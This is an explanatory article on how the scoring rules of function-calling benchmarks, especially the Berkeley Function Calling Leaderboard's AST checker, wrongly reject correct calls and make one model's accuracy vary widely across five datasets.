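# Checker bias in function-calling benchmarks: how scoring rules make one model's accuracy vary across datasets

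## Function-calling benchmarks and how their answers are checked

Function calling, also known as tool use, lets a language model operate other software. The model writes a call, which names a function and gives a value for each of its arguments, and the surrounding program runs it. An assistant can use function calling to book a train seat, and a coding agent can use it to open a file. Function-calling benchmarks measure how well models write these calls. Each benchmark contains requests, descriptions of the available functions, and a record of the calls its creators consider correct. A program called a checker compares the model's call with that record and marks it right or wrong. The model's accuracy is the share of its calls marked right.

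The best-known of these benchmarks is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call it the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), a study of its scoring, places it among the leaderboards that developers cite most when they release a model. Other groups have applied BFCL's checker to datasets that the Berkeley team did not write. On those datasets, the checker can mark correct calls wrong, and far more often on some datasets than on others, so the same model can score well on one dataset and poorly on another.

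### One request and its answer

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the benchmark to another evaluation library, reproduces a typical item. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. Along with the request, the model receives a tool schema, a machine-readable description of each function it may call. The schema here describes a single function, `calc_binomial_probability`, with three required parameters: `n`, the number of trials, and `k`, the number of successes, are integers, and `p`, the probability of success, is a float (a number that can have a fractional part). A competent model answers with this call:

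`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

The reference answer, meaning the call that the dataset records as correct, is the same line, and any sensible checker passes it. Even so, the model is only one of the things that settle the verdict. Written out in full, a benchmark's accuracy over N items is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ C( M(xᵢ, sᵢ, f), rᵢ, sᵢ )

where xᵢ is the request, sᵢ the tool schema, f the prompt and output format, M the model, rᵢ the reference answer and C the checker, which returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A change in any of M, f, r or C can move the number.

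The format f matters because software has to find the call in the model's output before a checker can compare anything. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, one parser setting recovered calls in 0 of 200 cases, while a repaired parser recovered them in 197. An error in r can also affect scores. If the person who wrote the die item had recorded `p=60`, every model that gave the correct probability would fail the item. The rest of this section mostly covers C.

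### How BFCL's AST checker works

One way to check a call is to run it and look at the result. BFCL did this for the die item, which comes from a category of executable functions. The method needs a working copy of every function, and often an account with the company that provides it. The checker's code includes a warning that missing access keys make the executable categories inaccurate, and it sets a tolerance of 0.2 for results that change in real time. Patil and colleagues wanted a benchmark that could grow to thousands of functions in several programming languages, so they turned to static matching, which compares the text of a call with the reference answer without running the call. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to route requests to the cheapest adequate model, also uses static matching because its queries involve thousands of distinct functions,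 many of them private.

Static matching needs a reference answer that leaves room for harmless variation. In the categories that BFCL scores this way, the reference gives a list of acceptable values for each parameter. The die item in that form would read:

`calc_binomial_probability: n → [20], k → [5], p → [0.6]`

For a city parameter, the list of values the checker accepts might include both "New York" and "NYC". The dataset's makers have to think of such variants in advance.

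The open-source toolkit Llama Stack includes a port of the checker from BFCL's third version. Its code removes line breaks from the model's output, adds square brackets if they are missing, and passes the result to a parser. The parser produces an abstract syntax tree (AST), which splits the code into its parts and gives the AST checker its name. The checker then extracts the function name and the argument names with their values, so differences in spacing and in the order of named arguments are lost. Arithmetic is evaluated, so `p=3/5` becomes 0.6, and positional arguments (values given without a name) are discarded. If the model writes a sentence before its call, the parser reports a syntax error and the checker marks the item wrong.

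Next, the function name must match the one in the schema exactly. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation of an evaluation framework that runs the benchmark, describes a switch that adjusts this rule by reconciling dots and underscores, for models that do not use dots in function names.

The checker then checks which parameters the call contains. The call must include every parameter the schema requires. The checker reports any parameter in the call as unexpected unless it appears in both the schema and the reference answer. A model therefore fails the item if it fills in an optional parameter that the reference answer doesn't mention, whatever value it chose.

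For each remaining parameter, the program compares the value's type with the type in the schema, using a fixed table of eight type names (string, integer, float, boolean, array, tuple, dict and any). It accepts a whole number where the schema requires a float, but rejects 5.0 as an integer. For arrays, the type check goes one level deep. The type names suit BFCL's own schemas, but the table lacks two names used in JSON Schema, the common standard for describing structured data: "object", where BFCL has "dict", and "number", where BFCL would usually have "float". Agarwal and colleagues found that looking up "object" causes a program error, and the item counts as wrong regardless of what the model wrote. In Llama Stack's port, the surrounding code catches that error and records it as a failure to decode the model's output, so the log shows a syntax mistake by the model when the actual fault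 is a type name missing from the checker's table.

The checker then looks at the value itself, which must be in the list of acceptable answers. For strings, it first normalises both sides by deleting spaces and the characters `, . / - _ * ^`, converting everything to lower case, and turning single quotation marks into double ones. According to a comment in the code, this avoids penalising a model for a missing comma or space in a date such as April 1, 2024. Agarwal and colleagues describe BFCL's string comparison as insensitive only to case; the ported code ignores more differences than that, though it still treats "15 June" and "15th June" as different. A list must match one of the acceptable lists in full, including the order of its elements. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a paper on training models to call functions, describes the list rule in the same way. The checker goes through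 dictionaries, which pair keys with values, one key at a time, and according to a comment in the code it does not handle dictionaries inside dictionaries.

The last step checks parameters that the model left out. The checker allows an omission only if the reference answer's list of acceptable values includes an empty string, and it ignores any default in the schema. Suppose the die function had an optional fourth parameter, `decimals`, with a default of 2. A call without `decimals` would pass if the reference answer listed `[2, ""]` but fail if it listed only `[2]`, even though omitting the parameter would have the same effect as passing 2.

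The following table applies these rules to seven ways of answering the die item.

| Arguments in the call | Verdict | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| `n=20, k=5, p=0.6` | right | all steps pass |
| `k=5, p=0.6, n=20` | right | order of named arguments has no effect |
| `n=20, k=5, p=3/5` | right | parser computes 0.6 |
| `20, 5, 0.6` | wrong | parser discards unnamed values, so `n` counts as missing |
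| `n=20, k=5.0, p=0.6` | wrong | type check on `k` |
| `n=20, k=5, p="0.6"` | wrong | type check on `p` |
| `n=20, k=5, p=60` | wrong | 60 is not in the list for `p` |

Of the four rejections, the one for `p=60` is clearly deserved. The two for type errors are debatable, since some software would convert the values and some would reject them. Rejecting the unnamed values is harder to defend, because in Python that call does the same computation, provided the function takes its parameters in the order of the schema. Only some models can make this mistake. EvalScope distinguishes models that use a native function-calling interface, which returns arguments with their names attached, from models that write calls as ordinary text in reply to a prompt. The same model could therefore lose points for unnamed values when it writes calls as text but not when it uses the native interface.

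Some requests need several calls at once. Agarwal and colleagues give an example from BFCL in which a user wants the sales tax on three purchases, in Chicago, Sacramento and Portland. None of the calls depends on another, so their order should not matter. The checker first rejects the item if the number of calls differs from the number in the reference answer. It then goes through the reference calls in order and pairs each with the first unused model call that passes all the steps above. If any reference call is left unpaired, the whole item is marked wrong, so a model that gets two of three calls right gets no credit. The pairing is greedy, meaning that the checker never revises an earlier match. A correct answer can therefore fail when two model calls match the first reference call but only one of them matches the second, because the checker may pair that one with the first. This requires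 overlapping lists of acceptable answers, which should be rare.

A more ordinary problem in the same example is that a model might write "IL" for Illinois. Agarwal and colleagues regard that as equally correct, but the AST checker accepts it only if the list includes "IL".

### False rejections, false acceptances and bias

A false rejection (false negative) is a correct answer that the checker marks wrong, and a false acceptance (false positive) is a wrong answer that it marks right. The call with unnamed values is likely a false rejection. The string rule can cause false acceptances because it removes hyphens. "2024-11-2" and "2024-1-12" both become "2024112", so the checker cannot distinguish 2 November from 12 January when dates are written this way.

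Occasional errors of either kind would do little harm if they were spread evenly across models and datasets. Checker bias, in which the checker's rules systematically produce false rejections or false acceptances, is more serious. The missing "object" type, for example, will repeatedly affect a dataset full of nested objects but may never affect one of plain numbers and short strings. Agarwal and colleagues traced the false rejections they studied to five such recurring faults in the rules.

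The effect on a score is simple arithmetic. Let a be the share of a model's answers that are truly correct, r the share of those correct answers that the checker rejects, and w the share of the wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on each of two datasets, and the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If the checker rejects 2% of the correct calls on one dataset and 50% on the other, the measured accuracies are 83.3% and 42.5%. The scores differ by 40.8 percentage points (pp) even though the model is equally accurate on both datasets. Such a gap is an evaluation artefact, meaning a difference in scores caused by the measuring procedure rather than the model's ability.

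The formula also shows why false rejections deserve most of the attention when models are strong. At 85% true accuracy, false acceptances can raise the score by at most 15 points, because only 15% of the answers are wrong, while false rejections can lower it by up to 85. For a weak model, false acceptances can change the score more.

Artefacts can also come from sources other than the checker. The parser that recovered nothing from 200 cases produced one before any checker had run, and a wrong reference answer produces one even when the checker is perfectly designed. The score alone can't distinguish all three causes, because each makes the model appear to fail more often than it should.

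### Other kinds of checker

The AST checker is stricter than some alternatives and looser than others. The strictest is exact string matching, which compares the output with the reference answer character by character. It is trivial to write, but it would reject the second row of the table above because the arguments are in a different order.

A state-based checker runs the model's calls in a simulated environment, such as a toy file system or a mock stock-trading account, and compares the resulting state with the expected one. BFCL uses this method for its multi-turn tasks, which involve several requests in one conversation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this method gives credit to a model that recovers from a failed call within the same turn, whereas comparing the text of the calls would not. The method works only where somebody has built the simulation, and it also depends on a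 reference. *Asking Earns Nothing* describes each multi-turn item in BFCL as having one scripted user and one recorded sequence of correct calls.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the output and the reference answer and decides whether the output is correct. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses judges even for BFCL's single-turn items. Its prompt tells the judge to follow BFCL's AST standard strictly and to return a score of 0 or 1 with its reasoning. But the prompt also allows some conversion between strings and integers, which the AST checker's type rule does not. A judge that followed the prompt exactly could therefore still disagree with the AST checker.

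*CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of 109 conversations, has a mixed design. It uses the tree comparison from BFCL's second version, but a separate model scores how closely string values agree with the reference. All other values must match exactly. Accuracy on CONFETTI is therefore a different quantity from accuracy under BFCL's checker, even for the same outputs.

### BFCL's current version and what its score contains

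BFCL has expanded since it introduced AST matching. The first version tested single and parallel calls. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, released the second in August 2024, with requests and functions contributed by companies and open-source users. The third followed a month later and added multi-turn tasks and state-based scoring. The current version, V4, adds web search, memory management and tests of sensitivity to output format, according to *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Gorilla's page for the official software package. The package (release 2026.3.23) saves the model's answers before scoring them in a separate step, so anyone with the saved file can rescore the answers with a different checker without paying for new model output.

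With each version AST matching has come to account for less of the headline score. EvalScope gives the V4 formula:

| Group of tasks | Weight | How the checker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Non-live single-turn | 10% | AST matching |
| Live (user-contributed) single-turn | 10% | AST matching |
| Hallucination | 10% | whether the output contains any call at all |
| Multi-turn | 30% | resulting state |
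| Agentic (web search and memory) | 40% | outcome of the task |

The two groups scored by AST matching, which compares argument values with a list of acceptable answers, therefore make up 20% of the V4 score but 49% of the test items (2,501 of 5,106, according to EvalScope's published sample counts).

Items in the hallucination group offer the model only functions that do not fit the request, so the correct response is to call none of them. Checking this requires no comparison of values, but it still depends on the parser. Llama Stack's port treats any output the parser cannot decode as containing no call. A model that tries to call an irrelevant function but garbles the syntax therefore passes the item, which is a false acceptance.

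The weights limit how much the AST checker's errors can lower a model's overall V4 score. In a small EvalScope demonstration run, the model qwen-plus scored 85% on both AST groups and 52.1% overall. If the checker had wrongly rejected enough calls to lower both group scores by 10 points, the overall score would have fallen by 2 points, to 50.1%. That could reorder models with close scores, but it would not make a strong model look weak.

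Published V4 figures do not always use the full formula. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated model training, left out the web-search tasks, which need a paid search service, and rescaled the remaining weights. The 20% also applies only to the leaderboard. If a developer runs the AST checker on a separate collection of single-turn requests, it determines the entire score, with no multi-turn or agentic tasks to dilute its errors. It is also applied to schemas and reference answers that its creators never saw.

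## One model's answers scored by two checkers on five datasets

In a May 2026 paper, revised in November, Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured how BFCL's AST checker behaves on datasets that other groups wrote. To train their router, the program that picks a model for each request, they needed to judge every answer from every candidate model. They tried BLEU, which measures how much two texts overlap, but dropped it because a call can closely resemble the reference answer and still do the wrong thing. AST matching suited the task better, but BFCL's checker marked wrong many calls that they considered correct, so they wrote a repaired version and scored the same answers with both.

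The comparison covers OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat on five datasets. The Berkeley team built its checker for one of them, BFCL's single-turn items. xLAM-60K, from the software company Salesforce, contains 60,000 single-turn requests. Glaive Function Calling v2 is the largest, with 83,814 examples from conversations. Hermes Function Calling v1, from the AI developer Nous Research, has 8,940 examples, a mix of single-turn and multi-turn requests. CONFETTI has 109 conversations, with 506 points where the model should call a function. The researchers converted the other four datasets to BFCL's format before scoring.

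GPT-5.3-chat answered each request once, at its default temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer). It received the tool schemas through its native function-calling interface and had no system prompt, meaning no standing instructions ahead of the conversation. The two accuracies for each dataset were:

| Dataset | BFCL's AST checker | Repaired checker | Gap (pp) |
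|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL single-turn | 84.13% | 86.73% | 2.60 |
| Hermes | 59.73% | 86.49% | 26.76 |
| Glaive | 43.99% | 88.46% | 44.47 |
| xLAM-60K | 17.35% | 82.32% | 64.97 |
| CONFETTI | 0.00% | 53.16% | 53.16 |

Only the checker changes within a row. Both checkers score the same saved answers, so randomness in the model's output can't cause a gap between their scores. The requests, schemas and reference answers change from row to row, so differences down a column can have several causes.

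GPT-5.3-chat's score on BFCL is nearly five times its score on xLAM in the first column, but the two scores differ by 4.4 points in the second.

### What the gap counts

Write uᵢ for the verdict (1 or 0) of BFCL's checker on answer i and vᵢ for that of the repaired one. The difference between the two accuracies on n answers is the average of vᵢ − uᵢ. This term is 0 when the checkers agree, +1 when only the repaired checker accepts the answer, and −1 when only BFCL's checker accepts it. Therefore

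accuracy gap = (answers only the repaired checker accepts − answers only BFCL's checker accepts) / n

For xLAM-60K the answers divide as follows. The two rounded counts follow from the published accuracies.

| | Repaired checker: right | Repaired checker: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL's checker: right | about 10,090 | 323 |
| BFCL's checker: wrong | 39,302 | about 10,285 |

The gap is (39,302 − 323) / 60,000, or 65.0 pp. With this many answers, the sampling error is less than half a point.

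This is arithmetic, so it holds whichever checker is right. It also means that the checkers can disagree often even when the gap is small. If each checker accepted 5,000 answers that the other rejected, the gap would be zero despite 10,000 disagreements. Few disagreements cancel out on xLAM. The checkers disagree on 39,625 answers, about two thirds of the dataset, and BFCL's checker is the one that rejects the answer in 99% of those cases.

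### How similar accuracy turns into scattered scores

How much of a gap is BFCL's error depends on which verdicts are correct. Agarwal and colleagues treat the repaired checker's verdicts as correct. On that assumption, the 39,302 answers are false rejections by BFCL and the 323 are false acceptances.

These verdicts give the values in the earlier formula, measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w. On xLAM, the true accuracy, a, is 82.32%. The repaired checker accepts about 49,390 answers, and the original checker rejects 39,302 of them, so r, the share of correct answers it rejects, is 80%. The repaired checker rejects about 10,610 answers, and the original accepts 323 of them, so w, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 3%.

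The same calculation puts r at about 3% on BFCL's own items, 33% on Hermes, 50% on Glaive and 100% on CONFETTI. These rates account for nearly all the scatter in the first column. Leaving out CONFETTI, the repaired accuracies average 86.0%, and none is more than four points away from that. Suppose, then, that the model were right exactly 86% of the time on every dataset and that BFCL's checker never accepted a wrong answer. Its scores would be 86% × (1 − r):

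| Dataset | r | 86% × (1 − r) | Actual score from BFCL's checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL single-turn | 3% | 83.4% | 84.13% |
| Hermes | 33% | 57.6% | 59.73% |
| Glaive | 50% | 43.0% | 43.99% |
| xLAM-60K | 80% | 17.2% | 17.35% |
| CONFETTI | 100% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

A model with one fixed accuracy would therefore have produced almost the same scores. The largest gap between predicted and actual scores, two points on Hermes, is mostly because BFCL's checker also accepted some answers that the repaired checker rejected. On CONFETTI, the assumed 86% accuracy makes no difference, because a checker that rejects every correct answer gives any model a score of zero unless it also accepts some wrong answers.

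The formula is older than language models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges, using the medical terms for diagnostic tests, sensitivity (1 − r) and specificity (1 − w). They show that an imperfect checker overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below w / (r + w) and understates it when the true accuracy is above that threshold. A judge with w = 30% and r = 10% overstates the accuracy of every model that is right less than 75% of the time. For BFCL's checker on xLAM, the threshold is about 4%, so the checker understates the accuracy of practically any model worth testing.

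Solving the formula for a gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the classic way to estimate prevalence from an error-prone measurement:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − w) / (1 − r − w)

A developer who wanted to keep BFCL's checker and correct its scores would have to estimate r and w from a hand-checked sample of each dataset, because the error rates depend on both the checker and the dataset. With the 3% rejection rate from BFCL's own items and w set to zero, the corrected score for xLAM would be 17.9%, still more than 64 points below the repaired figure in the table.

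The corrected estimate can be poor even when the rates are correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately and cites a result that its variance grows with the inverse square of 1 − r − w. On xLAM, 1 − r − w is about 0.17, which multiplies the variance by roughly 33. On CONFETTI it is zero, so the correction would divide by zero. No statistical adjustment can recover an accuracy from identical verdicts, so another checker or a person would have to rescore the saved answers.

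### How much of the spread disappears

The model's accuracy on its best and worst datasets differs by 84 percentage points under BFCL's checker and by 35 points under the repaired checker. CONFETTI has the lowest score under both checkers. Without it, the gap is 67 points under BFCL's checker and 6 points under the repaired one.

The standard deviation, which unlike the range uses all five scores, also falls by more than half, from 30 pp to 13 pp. The dataset with the highest score changes from BFCL's own items under BFCL's checker to Glaive under the repaired one.

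The 6 pp figure is the more informative of the two repaired spreads, because CONFETTI differs from the others in ways that no change of checker would remove. Its requests depend on long, human-written conversations, and Agarwal and colleagues corrected dozens of wrong reference answers in it. It is also small. In the revised paper, GPT-5.3-chat gets 38.5% on the 52 CONFETTI items set aside for testing the router, against 53.16% on the full dataset. Chance would usually account for a difference of up to about 14 points in a sample of 52, slightly less than the difference here. On the nearly 6,000 xLAM test items, the model gets 82.1%, almost exactly its score on the full dataset.

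Pooling the datasets into one score gives the larger ones more weight, and Glaive and xLAM make up 92% of the entries. On the four outside datasets combined, the model scores 34% under BFCL's checker and 86% under the repaired one, a gap of about 51 pp. Dropping Glaive and xLAM leaves mostly Hermes and shrinks the gap to 28 pp. Neither gap is a general error rate for BFCL's checker. A developer whose requests resemble BFCL's own might lose two or three points to it, while one whose requests resemble xLAM's might lose 65.

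### Whose verdicts count as true

The paper calls an answer a false negative when BFCL's checker rejects it and the repaired checker accepts it. The researchers wrote the repaired checker, so a "false negative" is a disagreement between BFCL's checker and their own rules. If those rules are too lenient, some "false negatives" are wrong calls that BFCL's checker was right to reject, and the repaired accuracies are too high. This is most likely to happen in a fallback that accepts some differently worded strings when a small language model rates them as similar enough.

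If the repaired checker is too lenient, so that one in ten of the 39,302 disputed xLAM answers is really wrong, but it is right about everything else, the model's true accuracy drops from 82.3% to roughly 75.8%. The share of correct answers that BFCL's checker rejects drops from 80% to 78%. The model's accuracy is therefore less certain than the table's two decimal places suggest, but the conclusion that BFCL's checker rejects most correct xLAM answers would hold unless the repaired checker were wrong about well over half of the disputed answers. A small amount of leniency could, however, account for the entire 2.6-point gap on BFCL's own items.

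The table also covers only one model, though Agarwal and colleagues ran seven others on these datasets. Another model might write dates differently or fill in optional parameters more often, and so trigger BFCL's rules more or less often. The faults that Agarwal and colleagues use to explain their repairs come from GPT-5.3-chat's answers, so the repairs may suit that model's answers better than other models' answers.

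The five datasets are also not fully independent. One of the three parts of Hermes comes from Glaive, so a fault that affects Glaive's examples will tend to appear in both rows.

The first column also depends on how the datasets were converted into BFCL's format. Renaming the type "object" to "dict" during conversion would have avoided the error that "object" causes, and would probably have narrowed the gap without any change to the checker. Another team could therefore get different numbers from the same datasets and checker.

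### CONFETTI's original scores

GPT-5.3-chat scored 0.00% on CONFETTI under AST matching. *CONFETTI*, the dataset's own paper, also used AST matching and reports scores for 11 models, from 18.30% for Claude 3 Haiku to 40.91% for Amazon's Nova Pro. All 11 are older than GPT-5.3-chat.

The two experiments differ in several ways. CONFETTI adapted BFCL's code to its own data and gave partial credit for strings, based on ratings from a model called AlignScore. It set the temperature to 0, and its system prompt told the model to output only the first call when a task needed several in sequence. GPT-5.3-chat had no such instruction, and a model that writes two calls where the reference answer has one fails for that reason alone. Agarwal and colleagues had also edited the requests or reference answers of about a quarter of the entries.

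The headline scores average over different units as well. CONFETTI groups its 506 calls into 313 chains, a chain being the calls a model must make before it returns to the user. The score for a chain is the product of the scores for its calls, so two calls that each earn 0.5 give the chain 0.25. Nova Pro averaged 52.57% on the 220 chains with one call, 17.29% on the 46 with two, 17.71% on the 25 with three, and 0% on the 22 longer ones. The average over all chains is

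(220 × 52.57 + 46 × 17.29 + 25 × 17.71 + 22 × 0) / 313 = 40.91%

which matches the paper's table of results and suggests that the 40.01% in its abstract is a misprint. Across the 11 models, scores on single-call chains run from 26% to 53%.

Nova Pro's 52.57% is hard to compare with the similar 53.16% that GPT-5.3-chat gets from the repaired checker. Nova Pro's score includes partial credit and covers only the single-call chains, while GPT-5.3-chat's is the percentage of all 506 calls it got right.

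Multiplying scores within a chain can only lower them, so it cannot explain why the original scores are higher than zero. The prompt cannot explain it either, because the repaired checker accepted 269 of GPT-5.3-chat's answers without that prompt, and BFCL's checker rejected all of them. Partial credit for strings probably explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because many calls contain values with only one natural spelling, such as an airport code, and a strict string rule should have passed at least a few. An exact zero looks more like the result of a fault that stops the checker before it compares any values. If so, CONFETTI must have dealt with that fault when it extended BFCL's code, and its nonzero scores are evidence that AST matching can work on the dataset with code adapted to it.

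### A case where softer matching changed little

Changing the matching rules does not always move scores this far. In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a way of briefly retraining a model on examples similar to a request it is unsure about. They mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on four function-calling benchmarks: NexusRaven, Seal-Tools, API-Bank and ToolAlpaca. Exact matching penalized trivial string differences, such as "fatigued" instead of the reference answer's "fatigue", so they switched to a softer rule that ignores capitalization and small changes in word form. This changed performance by only 2–3%.

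The model's low accuracy might explain a little of why the softer rule changed its score so little. Its starting accuracy averaged 54.7%, ranging from 38% on ToolAlpaca to 70% on API-Bank, which left fewer correct answers to reject. If 2–3% means percentage points and the softer rule accepted only correct answers, exact matching had been rejecting about 4 to 5.5% of the correct ones. At 86% accuracy, the same rates would lower the score by 3 to 5 points, far less than 65. These rates are close to the 3% that BFCL's checker rejects on its own dataset.

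The better explanation is that Acikgoz and colleagues changed much less. Their softer rule affects only the surface form of strings. Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the checker handles type names, list order, default values and nested data, any of which can affect thousands of items in a dataset. The 2–3% is also a difference between two checkers, so it doesn't include errors that both make. BFCL's checker already ignores case in strings, so the 17.35% score on xLAM includes part of the softening that Acikgoz and colleagues introduced.

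## The matching rules that rejected correct calls

To find the cause of the gaps, Agarwal and colleagues studied calls that BFCL's checker had rejected on all five datasets. They describe five recurring faults and illustrate them with seven of GPT-5.3-chat's answers. Llama Stack's port can be used to test their account because it comes from the same version of BFCL they used, though it may differ slightly from the copy they ran. The port's code would reject all seven calls, as they report, but some for a different reason than the one they give.

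### Array order

One of the rejected calls searches for books:

`search_books(keywords=["haunted house", "mystery"], genre="mystery")`

The reference answer has the same two keywords as the model's call, but in the opposite order. BFCL's checker requires lists to match in order, so the call fails. The port's code works as Agarwal and colleagues describe.

The repaired checker compares flat arrays as multisets, which ignore order but count duplicates, so `["a", "b"]` equals `["b", "a"]` but not `["a", "b", "b"]`.

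The original checker would also have accepted the call if the reference had listed both orders. Two keywords need only one extra entry, but a list of n different elements has n! orders, which is 120 for five elements and more than 3.6 million for ten. BFCL's format has no shorter way to mark a list as unordered.

### Omitted defaults

Another call asks for a ranking of players:

`top_players_by_matchmaking(limit=50)`

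The reference call has `limit=50` and `page=0`. The schema describes `page` as defaulting to 0, so the model's call, which omits `page`, requests the same page of results. The checker still reports `page` as missing.

Agarwal and colleagues write that BFCL treats every parameter in the reference as required. The code does ignore the default, as they say, but a call can omit a parameter if the reference lists an empty string among its acceptable values. The call without `page` would pass if the reference had `page → [0, ""]` and the schema did not list `page` as required.

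The repaired checker extracts the default from the description and accepts the omission only if that default equals the reference value. If the reference had `page=2`, leaving out `page` would still be wrong.

A model's tendency to omit defaults can depend on how it receives the schema. Code in an app on Hugging Face adapts BFCL-style schemas to different companies' interfaces. For Google's models, it moves each default into the description, because Google's schema format had no field for defaults. For Cohere's models, an optional setting also marks parameters that have defaults as required. A model given a schema that marks `page` as required will probably write `page=0` and pass, while another might sensibly leave it out and fail. The checker's fault can therefore lower some models' scores more than others'.

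### Strings and timestamps

Two examples concern text. In one, the model gave a birthdate as `1990-05-15T00:00:00`, while the reference has the same timestamp with a final `Z`, which marks Coordinated Universal Time. Without it, the timestamp is strictly in local time, but that hardly matters for a date of birth. In the other, the model wrote "15 June" and "Office conference room" where the reference has "15th June" and "office conference room".

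Agarwal and colleagues' description of the string comparison as insensitive only to case doesn't fit the port's code, which also removes spaces and some punctuation. It doesn't fit their own example either, because they give the capital O in "Office" as one of the differences behind the second rejection. After the port's clean-up, the checker compares these strings:

| Argument | Model's value | Reference value | Match |
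|---|---|---|---|
| birthdate | `19900515t00:00:00` | `19900515t00:00:00z` | no |
| date | `15june` | `15thjune` | no |
| location | `officeconferenceroom` | `officeconferenceroom` | yes |

The second call therefore fails because of "15th" alone.

The checker's error message may have caused the confusion. When a string fails, the message lists the acceptable values and adds "Case insensitive", but doesn't mention spaces or punctuation. A researcher who read the logs but not the function would understand the rule as the paper describes it.

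The description is partly correct. The clean-up leaves colons, plus signs, exclamation marks and brackets in place, so "2:30 PM" and "2.30 PM" don't match. It also skips strings in nested lists, where even a difference in capitalization prevents a match. But many of the most common harmless variations, such as a missing comma in "Paris, France", never caused a rejection in the port's version of the checker. String matching probably accounts for fewer of the rejections than the paper's wording suggests.

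The repaired checker normalises case, whitespace, punctuation and timestamp formats. If two strings still differ and the reference contains a space, the checker measures their similarity with DistilBERT, a small language model, and accepts the match if the score is at least 0.85 out of 1.

### Unknown type names and nested objects

The call to `sync_salesforce_data` has one argument, `authentication_details`, an object that contains two nested objects with login details for two business systems. GPT-5.3-chat's output matched the reference byte for byte, but BFCL's checker marked it wrong.

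The schema gives the argument's type as "object", one of the names missing from the checker's table, so the checker stops with an error before it compares any values. The port's code confirms this. The checker looks up types only for the arguments in the model's call, so a model that leaves out an optional object avoids the error. JSON Schema also labels a function's whole set of parameters "object", but the checker never looks up that label. If it did, every call to a function described in the standard way would fail.

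The other missing name, "number", may affect more functions than "object", since few functions need nested login details but many take a price, a distance or a temperature. If a currency converter's schema gives the type of `amount` as "number", the checker will reject every correct call to that function.

The port's code has two more lookups that can fail in the same way, and neither is among the paper's five faults. The checker looks up a list of required parameters in every schema and an element type for every array, but JSON Schema makes both optional.

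The mismatch is easy to miss because it causes no trouble when the model receives the schema. The app on Hugging Face has a translation table that turns BFCL's "dict" into "object" and "float" into "number". The table also accepts "object" and "number", and the code treats any name not in the table as a string. The app changes only a copy of the schema, leaving the dataset as it was. With software like this, the model can read a dataset that uses JSON Schema's names and answer normally, and the error appears only during scoring.

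The call to `calculate_gpa` passes a list of objects, each with a course and a grade, in a different order from the reference. It also fails at the type lookup, because the checker looks up the type of the list's elements as well. The call would still fail if the type were renamed, because the function for lists of dictionaries compares them position by position. Their order must match, according to a comment in the code.

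The repair adds both missing names to the table and checks each nested object against its own part of the schema. It also ignores the order of objects in a list. The paper describes this as a set comparison in one place and a multiset comparison in another. The difference matters if a list contains the same object twice, because a set ignores the repetition.

The repaired table maps "number" to Python's integer type, which looks wrong for a value such as 2.5. BFCL's type check would still accept 2.5 if the reference value is also fractional, because it accepts a value whose type matches either the schema or the reference.

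### Lists of lists

The other output that failed despite being identical to its reference passes three lists of numbers to a function that finds their common elements:

`find_common_elements(arrays=[[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]])`

BFCL's references list alternative values for each parameter, so the checker treated the three inner lists as three alternative answers and required the model's value to equal one of them. It would have accepted `[1,2,3,4,5]` alone, but it rejected the complete set of three lists.

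Agarwal and colleagues say that the checker cannot tell a true list of lists from a list of alternatives, so the call can never match. The port's code supports this only for a reference stored without BFCL's outer list. Compare two ways of storing the same answer:

- `arrays → [[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]]` gives three alternatives, and the call fails.
- `arrays → [[[1,2,3,4,5], [2,3,4,6,7], [2,3,8,9,10]]]` gives one alternative, which is the complete set, and the call passes.

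The reference evidently reached the checker in the first form, probably because the extra pair of brackets was lost when the researchers converted the dataset to BFCL's format. To work around this, their repaired checker treats the value as a true list of lists if the schema defines the elements as arrays.

A missing outer list would also change the explanation of the book search. If the reference for `keywords` was stored as `["mystery", "haunted house"]`, the checker would treat it as two alternative strings and reject the model's list in either order. The paper's explanation assumes that the outer list was there. The conversion can't have dropped it everywhere, because the checker would then compare each text argument with the individual letters of the reference, and a score such as Hermes's 59.73% would be hard to explain.

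The clearest false rejections in the paper are the two outputs identical to the reference, because even exact string matching would accept them. The other cases leave more room for disagreement. Someone could argue that "15 June" should fail against "15th June", or that keyword order might affect a search.

### What BFCL's own data provide

The same rules reject few correct calls on BFCL, the dataset they were written for. Of GPT-5.3-chat's 2,351 answers to BFCL's single-turn items, the original checker rejected 67 that the repaired checker accepted. BFCL's schemas use the type names in the checker's table, and its reference answers can list alternative spellings and mark parameters that a model may omit.

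Comments in the port's code show that the programmers relied on this. On the function that compares dictionaries, they wrote, "The current dataset only contains simple dictionaries, so this is sufficient." In another comment, they wrote that checking types more than one level deep would be very complex and that the current use did not need it. Both decisions were reasonable for a checker with one dataset.

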